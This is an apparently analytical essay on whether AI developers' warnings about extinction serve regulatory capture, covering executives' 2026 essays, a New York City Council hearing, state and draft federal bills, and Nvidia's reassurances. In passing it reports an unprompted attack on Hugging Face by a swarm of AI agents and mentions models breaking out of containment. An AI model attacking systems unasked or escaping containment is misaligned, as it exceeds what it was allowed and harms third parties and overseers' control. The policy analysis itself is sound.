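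In September 2026, Amodei went well beyond testing. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI, which he thought could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

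Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei described the aim as giving developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a condition that a company would probably want in any slowdown.

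To explain why he changed his mind, he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous systems would behave. This scientific argument is plausible, but he rejected a slowdown when Anthropic was behind its competitors and supported one when it was among the leaders, who have more to lose from being overtaken.

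Altman and Musk also endorsed slower development within days of the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of disaster, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Altman and Amodei then briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, where, AP reported, the heads of AI companies described the technology as a possible worldwide risk. But the industry's warnings ran into "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

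### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October, the New York City Council questioned four developers under oath, which made it harder to call for regulation only in general terms. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reported that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had argued that companies that warn of threats from AI and ask for rules should answer to the city. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, while Meta had confirmed in late September that it would take part, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, stayed away despite a subpoena, and the city is pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

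A subpoena does not always mean a witness is unwilling. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that two of the three former employees who warned of catastrophe that day also testified under subpoena. Menin also had a stake, since the hearing was about a package of AI bills she had put forward. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for regulation for years, and if Menin is right, they had to be pushed into discussing it with a body that was about to regulate.

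Menin asked each of the four companies to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these levels "is remotely acceptable." She added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the companies could put a number on the risk.

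A respectable reason to refuse to give a number is that, without an agreed method, an invented figure would mislead lawmakers more than an admission of ignorance. Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. A number would appear in headlines and perhaps in lawsuits, and Anthropic was six weeks from selling shares, when companies are usually careful about what they say. The refusal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own public estimate of one in four.

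Dwyer's reasoning also depends on an estimate. If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, OpenAI can justify training a model only if it believes the chance is below 1%. Menin could reasonably have asked for the evidence behind that belief.

The day before the hearing, Politico published an interview in which Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Menin asked the companies why the public should accept this. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to put the technology in as many hands as possible. The two statements are compatible if Altman meant fraud or lost jobs and Dwyer meant catastrophe. But the council, which was worried about extinction, got a very different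 impression than Politico's readers did of how much danger OpenAI was willing to tolerate.

The companies' policy requests were mild. Alice Friend of Google supported a "comprehensive" federal framework, citing national security. That view is defensible for a technology that crosses borders, and the framework would also move decisions away from the council she was addressing. Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and said that state and local governments had a role. Menin grew frustrated at indirect answers, including on who should be legally liable when a model causes serious financial harm or death.

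### The essays of 30 November 2026

By the end of November Amodei had become much more specific. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a US law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

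Some of the proposal is against Anthropic's interest. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which would leave companies facing several sets of rules, and he did not ask for protection from civil liability. Other parts suit the company. He supported three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales. OpenAI backed the same bills, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei left a qualified agency to set the capability thresholds, so it is unknown how strict his proposal would be in practice.

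Amodei's stake had grown considerably. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. In the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9% on the day it was published, closing at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had fallen the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about encryption, so the rise cannot be credited to the essay alone or taken as proof that investors reward alarm. At most it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage.

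Altman and Brockman published their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about, but I am", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

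Altman's claim about risk was at least as strong as in 2023, but this essay asked less of government. In 2023 he had proposed an agency that could license models, whereas in November 2026 he and Brockman asked for shared standards that every developer should accept, and named no law or regulator. OpenAI has said elsewhere that its advanced products need regulation, so the essay may not be its full position. The essay makes clear why common rules would help OpenAI, which had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and wanted caution to stop putting it at a disadvantage.

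### Whether the claims followed the interests

The change in Altman's testimony between 2023 and 2025 is the clearest example of claims matching interests. He asked lawmakers to require licences in 2023, when OpenAI had a well-known lead and a new investment, and asked for lighter rules in 2025, when it needed far more capital and had to build quickly. AI had become more capable by then, which is not much of a reason to take fewer precautions.

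Altman may also have been just as worried as before but dropped his request for a licensing agency because it had no chance of success in 2025, when there was a new administration and the committee wanted to beat China. This explains the missing request better than the missing warnings, because he could have described the dangers without asking for an agency.

Financial self-interest alone explains the 2026 statements much less well. A chief executive about to sell shares would normally avoid saying that his industry needs to slow down, but Amodei said so two months before the sale. He was not pleasing the administration either. His November proposals would give government the power to stop his own company's work. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he also opposed broad preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, though companies that want lighter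 regulation usually ask for it.

The evidence had also changed by then. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and AI was doing a growing share of AI research. These developments explain why rival executives with different investors and different problems started asking for a slowdown in the same month, though public pressure after Coxon's resignation was also part of the reason. Both are consistent with the executives caring about money, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

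Their interests show more consistently in the policies they don't propose. Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei wrote that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote the critique of Amodei's November essay, argues that Amodei has to believe careful companies can make AI safe, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing ahead to set a good example. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. No developer's chief executive in the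 table has asked for anything like it. Amodei may well be right that a ban would fail, but his interest in Anthropic would give him strong reasons to think so even if he were wrong.

A third possibility is that the executives adapt to their listeners. In 2023 Altman warned senators who were worried about AI, and in 2025 he talked about growth to senators who wanted it. Amodei asked for testing and chip controls in both 2023 and 2026, but Anthropic's commercial interest also stayed the same, because the company has always sold itself as the safety-minded developer. His consistency is therefore weak evidence of independence, and would be stronger if he had kept giving the same advice after Anthropic's interests changed.

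Democratic victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. A company that wanted only the credit for requesting rules would then have had a reason to ask for less, because Congress might pass them. Amodei asked for more, though a company that expected new rules whatever it did would have had good reason to help write them.

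## The charge that extinction warnings serve regulatory capture

People who want much stricter rules for AI and people who want almost none have both accused developers of warning about extinction to shape the law in their own favour. Both call this regulatory capture, but they mean different things by it. Some think developers want to block smaller rivals. Others think developers are advertising the power of their products to investors, drawing attention away from the harm AI already does, or trying to replace strict laws with rules they write themselves. These charges need to be tested separately because evidence for one can count against another. For example, a company that lobbies for weak rules is unlikely to be using those rules to block smaller rivals.

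### How a company can gain from regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because governments can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A licensing rule may add only a few dollars to each customer's yearly bill, so few customers will bother to oppose it, while the handful of licensed firms gain enough to lobby hard for it.

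Later writers widened the idea. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence in the US, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Weak rules and lax enforcement can qualify, as can barriers to entry. By this definition, an extinction warning cannot be capture in itself. Anyone alleging capture has to identify a bad policy that the warning helped bring about, or at least one that the company is seeking.

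A company can even profit from a rule that increases its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy, raising rivals' costs, in a 1983 paper. Suppose a leading developer sells a million subscriptions at $20 a month, and each costs $12 to supply, for a monthly profit of $8 million. A new safety rule then adds $1 to its cost per subscription and $3 to its smaller rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices by $3, the leader can raise its own by $2, keep its customers and make $9 on each subscription. Its monthly profit would then rise to $9 million, even though the rule adds $1 million to its costs.

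Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists argued on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the same laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists could be sincere, and the theory applies whether or not they were right about drink.

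Safety rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a firm with sales of $50 million, but 0.02% for a firm with sales of $50 billion.

A threshold removes this effect. If the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the small firm pays nothing, the large one still pays 0.02% of its revenue, and a company just over the line pays 2%. A threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can cover a start-up with no revenue. But a company must raise a lot of money to train a model that large, and a $10 million compliance bill adds only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

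### Precedents in chemicals and tobacco

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, when scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The company resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it began to support international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, and a worldwide limit would push customers from a cheap product that many firms could make towards newer ones that few could. The scientific evidence had also become much stronger by then, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to profit.

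Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products. Its main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act after Philip Morris's leading brand. Restrictions on advertising tend to protect the brand that smokers already know best. The law therefore had the support of a company that stood to benefit commercially, as well as anti-smoking groups that backed it on public health grounds.

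In both cases the accusation was about a specific rule and a specific advantage, which outsiders could examine. CFCs also destroy ozone and cigarettes kill, regardless of what DuPont and Philip Morris hoped to gain.

### Blocking smaller rivals

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. That same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei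 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture AI regulation.

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

These accusers also had stakes in the debate. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, Ng runs a fund that backs new AI companies, and Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those made by companies that seem to benefit from them, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

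The best evidence for the charge is Altman's 2023 proposal to senators that a federal agency license powerful models. Stigler expected industries to seek control over entry to their markets, and OpenAI was then the market leader. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not slow down smaller companies or open-source projects. Congress never acted on the proposal, so it is unknown whether the resulting rules would have slowed them down.

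State bills offer a better test because they have texts, thresholds and recorded positions:

| Bill | Coverage and main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train; safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
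| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers above the same compute threshold, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million; published safety plans and incident reports | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Developers of frontier models; published safety plans | Supported it | Urged Congress to build on it |
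| Massachusetts frontier AI bill, 2026 | In its stronger version, independent tests every six months, public reports and penalties | Endorsed the stronger version | Objected, then endorsed a version without those tests and penalties |

SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. It applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million on further training of a covered model. Very few start-ups could have spent that much. If developers warned of catastrophe in order to burden start-ups, this bill would have been a poor way to do it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Musk supported it, although his own AI company would have had to comply.

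The bill's opponents said it would hurt start-ups anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom gave almost the opposite reason for vetoing it in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold would have met his objection but strengthened the case that the law favoured large companies. Legislators therefore have to decide how much protection for small firms to give up for wider coverage.

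Anthropic's support for SB 53 can't be explained as an attempt to burden small firms, because the law largely exempts them. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. It also said that it already published its safety policy and test results, that other leading developers had similar practices, and that the law would hold every covered model to this standard. It warned that without the law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure.

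That last argument fits competition between large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big firms may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up. A developer that wanted to be careful but feared losing business to a careless one would want the same law, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's position on SB 53 which motive it has.

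Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 groups or individuals with expertise in AI policy in January and February 2024, among them congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three suggested that companies might use policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that developers had not yet found a way to make money from their products, which is no longer a good reason. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars, a reason that has held up much better. The sample was small, was not random and left out current employees of developers, but the interviews are useful evidence that the people who watched the lobbying did not share Andreessen's main concern.

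The threshold argument does not help the publishers of open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Sacks was among those who said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. His technical point is correct, and the models it applies to compete with Anthropic's.

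No open-weight developer, however large, could obey a rule that required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Small firms that build on free models would lose them, even if the law exempted those firms. SB 1047's sponsors partly addressed this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked for an outright ban on open weights. OpenAI publishes an open model and favours openness within a "national framework", but Axios found that it had not explained how this would work. The charge of blocking rivals is therefore most plausible on the issue of open weights, but nobody can confirm it until the companies propose a specific rule.

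### Advertising power to investors

Warning that AI could cause human extinction can also make it sound capable of a lot of valuable work. In September 2026, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that developers' calls for caution seemed meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public. He also thought the leading developers were building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and for partners such as Nvidia and Google.

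Rolfes combined two of the charges into one that avoids the problem with thresholds. If investors move their money from small developers to OpenAI and Anthropic because those two seem safer, the small developers suffer without any new law, so a legislature could not prevent this by exempting them. But he did not show how much money had moved for this reason, and investors have other reasons to prefer the companies with the most capable models.

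If extinction warnings reliably attracted capital, more companies should use them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI with human-level general ability. That year Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has profited from the AI boom perhaps more than any other company, compared the technology with a microwave oven. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were still playing down the danger of runaway AI in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these companies had trouble raising money. The warnings may still have helped Anthropic, a younger company that needed to distinguish itself from OpenAI.

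The timing of the warnings gives no clear answer either. Altman toned his down when OpenAI needed capital, while Amodei stepped his up before Anthropic's share sale. If both were trying to appeal to investors, they had opposite views of what investors wanted to hear.

Warnings also cause AI companies political trouble in Washington. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that White House staff were already irritated in May 2025 by Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In December 2025, Amodei spent a day trying to repair relations with the administration. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described the industry's leaders as a growing political liability. Extinction warnings may still help to raise money, but a company that wanted only to impress investors could have boasted about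 its models' skill at programming or biology and avoided most of this trouble.

### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the debate had returned to existential risk, drawing attention away from dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which she said is already used to kill people. The AP listed other subjects that companies might prefer to avoid, including data centres' effects on the environment, mass surveillance and the hacking incidents that developers had failed to prevent.

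Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports their three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate effects on society such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in all conditions.

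The experiments are good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is fixed. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction cannot use that hearing for facial recognition. Headlines in a survey are also a weak imitation of years of speeches and lobbying, and the participants were members of the public, not lawmakers.

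Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews, but most of their examples did not involve extinction. Companies told policymakers that regulation would help China win an arms race, or that safety came at the expense of innovation. One AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on text and image generation meant that law enforcement, military and surveillance uses were ignored. A company can distract lawmakers from surveillance by talking about economic growth just as well as by warning of extinction.

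The better evidence for distraction is what companies ask lawmakers to regulate. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic named biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research as the risks that concerned it. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, allowed the government to halt a model only for the first three. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) noted that the draft left out other harms, such as AI-enabled fraud.

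The omission would matter most if the bill stopped others from addressing fraud or surveillance. According to Anthropic, the draft let states protect children and whistleblowers and keep their ordinary liability law. So a narrow bill about catastrophe need not prevent other laws, though it may use up the time and goodwill Congress has for AI. Shoker's complaint is reasonable as a criticism of priorities. But she gave no evidence that the companies chose their subject for that purpose, and Amodei's September essay relied heavily on the Hugging Face attack, a present harm and an embarrassing one for the industry.

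### Rules that developers write for themselves

Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, made a different accusation in September 2026. He told the Associated Press that developers were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight by his old agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and chairs a forum of such evaluators, so he has an interest in how audits work. But his description was accurate, since Amodei's essay named the evaluation group METR as one that could examine Anthropic.

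Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an advocacy group for AI safety, told the AP that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. Kokotajlo believes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He accuses the companies of using a true warning to get less regulation than it justifies, which is a very different charge from Andreessen's.

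Within days, on 29 September, AI company leaders signed a 308-word voluntary accord with President Trump that committed them to safety protocols and internal monitoring teams, according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". The accord does not prove that the companies preferred it to legislation, because Trump had already refused to support binding limits, but it does show how easily public alarm can lead to promises that the companies themselves interpret.

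Anthropic's draft bill is a better test, because the company chose what to put in it. Politico obtained the text in October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises Politico's account as follows:

- Developers would have to keep safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Independent evaluators registered with the department would examine developers and their models. The developers could pay them directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.
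- An evaluator who found an imminent risk from one of the listed dangers would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
- The department could not halt a model on its own authority. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.
- No other federal agency could halt a model independently, and federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

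The word "imminent" makes the threshold hard to meet, even though 50 deaths is tiny compared with extinction. No one could use a forecast like Amodei's one in four to convince a judge that a particular model was about to kill 50 people. The Hugging Face attack would not have met the threshold either, because it caused neither that many casualties nor that much damage.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sided with Anthropic on the Massachusetts bill, argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his argument. He said officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer, and states would lose their own power to suspend a model.

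Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. But he said its powers to write new rules and to shut down a model in an emergency were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer. He also objected that the government would not license the auditors, who might then compete to offer developers the least troublesome inspection.

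Bullock suggested that there was an honest reason to keep the shutdown power weak, since a president could use a strong one to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. But a weak power would also protect Anthropic from a fair regulator, so the draft favoured the company in either case.

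The proposal to override state law was harder to defend. Anthropic had lobbied against federal preemption in 2025, and in June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that Anthropic's June framework allowed preemption only if the federal law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, and that the draft did not meet that standard.

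Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion. In his statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that the casualty threshold came from existing California law and that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left the states unconstrained. He also said that the draft went beyond earlier proposals by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and that it required developers to report when a model broke out of its containment and reached outside systems. He promised to revise the preemption section and to look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

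This charge has the most support of the four. Anthropic's warnings helped create demand for a federal law, and the company then offered Congress a draft that would have limited who could stop its models and how. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 thought companies were trying to change which institutions regulate AI. The draft would have done this explicitly, by giving the Commerce Department and one court sole federal power to halt a model.

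The draft was still stricter than current federal law, which has no such testing or reporting duties. Amodei's November proposals were stricter still and left the states more room to regulate. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position or, as Cimino said, the draft never contained everything the company wanted. By Wei and colleagues' definition, no capture has occurred, because Congress has not passed the bill.

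Evidence that AI companies want light regulation weakens the charge that they want rules that keep out rivals. The draft would have replaced several sets of state rules with one, reducing compliance costs for every covered developer, so it would have been a poor way to raise rivals' costs. OpenAI's preference for the milder Massachusetts bill also looks more like a wish for light rules than for barriers.

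### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the warnings point out that the warnings predate the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These statements are strong evidence that developers did not invent the idea to influence regulators, and they make it more likely that at least some developers believe it.

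Early warnings from AI executives are much weaker evidence about how they use the idea of extinction risk now. A company can benefit from an argument it didn't invent. Altman could have believed in the danger in 2015 and still have noticed in 2023 that a licensing agency would suit OpenAI. His quieter testimony in 2025 is also awkward for the defence based on his early warnings, because the fear was most prominent when he had the least commercial reason to express it.

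Many people who don't work for AI developers also fear that AI could cause extinction. Geoffrey Hinton has warned of it since leaving Google in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, have given the same warning. Surveys also find the concern among academic researchers. These people have little to gain from a law that protects OpenAI, so a desire for capture cannot explain their warnings. They may have other stakes, however, and agreeing with Amodei about the danger does not mean they would support his draft bill. Anthropic could also use a real risk to get a favourable law.

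Developers have also often fought binding rules, as most of them did with SB 1047. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said industry lobbyists tried to narrow the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. This opposition weakens Andreessen's version of the charge, in which large companies want heavy regulation. It supports Kokotajlo's version, in which they call for regulation in general but oppose specific rules. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support AI regulation much more in public than in private.

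### What a proven motive would change

If a developer's chief executive told his staff in a leaked email to talk about extinction because it would help the company win a favourable law, the email would prove the charge against that company. It would not show that AI is safe, because his reason for making a claim does not affect whether the claim is true. DuPont had a commercial interest in limits on CFCs, for example, but CFCs were still damaging the ozone layer.

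Before the email leaked, a lawmaker might have reasoned that he would be unlikely to frighten his own customers unless he had seen something alarming. Afterwards she would know that he would have given the same warning even if he had seen nothing, so his testimony would tell her very little. Her estimate of the risk should then return to what the other evidence supports, such as test results, published incidents and the opinions of people outside the company. She should not lower it further by treating the email as proof that the danger was invented.

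She should be more skeptical of the policy he asked for than of the risk he described. The email shows a motive to obtain a particular law, which she can compare with alternatives he did not propose. If a senator had discovered such an email from Anthropic in October 2026, it would have been a good reason to reread the preemption clause, but not to stop worrying about biological weapons.

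## Interests that favour reassurance

Lawmakers who ask what developers gain by warning about AI should also ask what others gain by offering reassurance. Those interests prove just as little about the technology, but they can affect which dangers lawmakers hear about and how soon.

### Who gains when lawmakers are calm

Nvidia, whose chips train many of the most advanced AI models, was worth about $5 trillion in mid-2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a fortune of $173 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*. A long pause in training would quickly reduce Nvidia's sales, whereas a developer could keep charging for its existing models. Chip sellers therefore have a more consistent interest in reassurance than developers do.

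Investors in AI start-ups lose money if new rules raise costs or delay a profitable sale. Publishers of open-weight models cannot recall them after release, so they benefit when lawmakers think misuse is unlikely. In a negligence case against a developer, the injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is easier if one of the developer's executives has predicted the harm in testimony.

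Governments that count on AI for growth have similar interests. Under a deal announced in August 2025, the US government was to take 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earned from certain chip sales in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to counter negative messages about AI before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

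The stock market adds to the pressure. When Huang resigned in November 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell to 11% below its October peak. President Trump helped him get his job back and later said "We stopped a market collapse", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges smuggling of systems containing its chips*. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Trump owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family holds some too. If she is right, the officials who decide on Nvidia's exports share its financial interest. By Thompson's definition, their conflict would be clearer than Huang's, because they owe their judgement to the public, while he openly speaks for a company.

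### Denial, speculation and competition with China

Huang has become the best-known opponent of AI alarm. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and that in September he told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. The 2030 claim is narrower than it sounds, since someone who fears catastrophe later this century might also put the risk before 2030 close to zero. Even so, it is a more precise forecast than the available evidence can support.

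Huang holds other forecasters to a stricter standard than he applies to himself. When asked about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause societal collapse, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, notes that Hinton himself had described such estimates as a "wild guess". Huang's criticism is therefore fair, but the same lack of evidence makes an estimate of zero a guess too.

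A milder form of reassurance is to accept that a danger is possible but call it too speculative to regulate. At a G20 event in September, Huang said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and not "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and compared AI with cars, which became safer as they developed. This approach works when accidents are small enough to learn from, but works badly for a catastrophe that leaves no time for a second attempt. Hypothetical harms can also become actual quickly. Before July 2026, an unprompted attack on another company by a swarm of AI agents would have counted as hypothetical.

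Competition with China is a different kind of argument because it concerns the drawbacks of caution rather than the size of the danger. A senator can believe that China is close behind and also that the technology might kill millions of people. The argument can also support different policies. Trump used it against slowing AI development at home. Huang, who says US companies should have the best chips first, has argued that export restrictions had not slowed China, so Nvidia should be free to sell China competitive chips. These positions are hard to combine into one strategy for beating China, but both increase Nvidia's sales.

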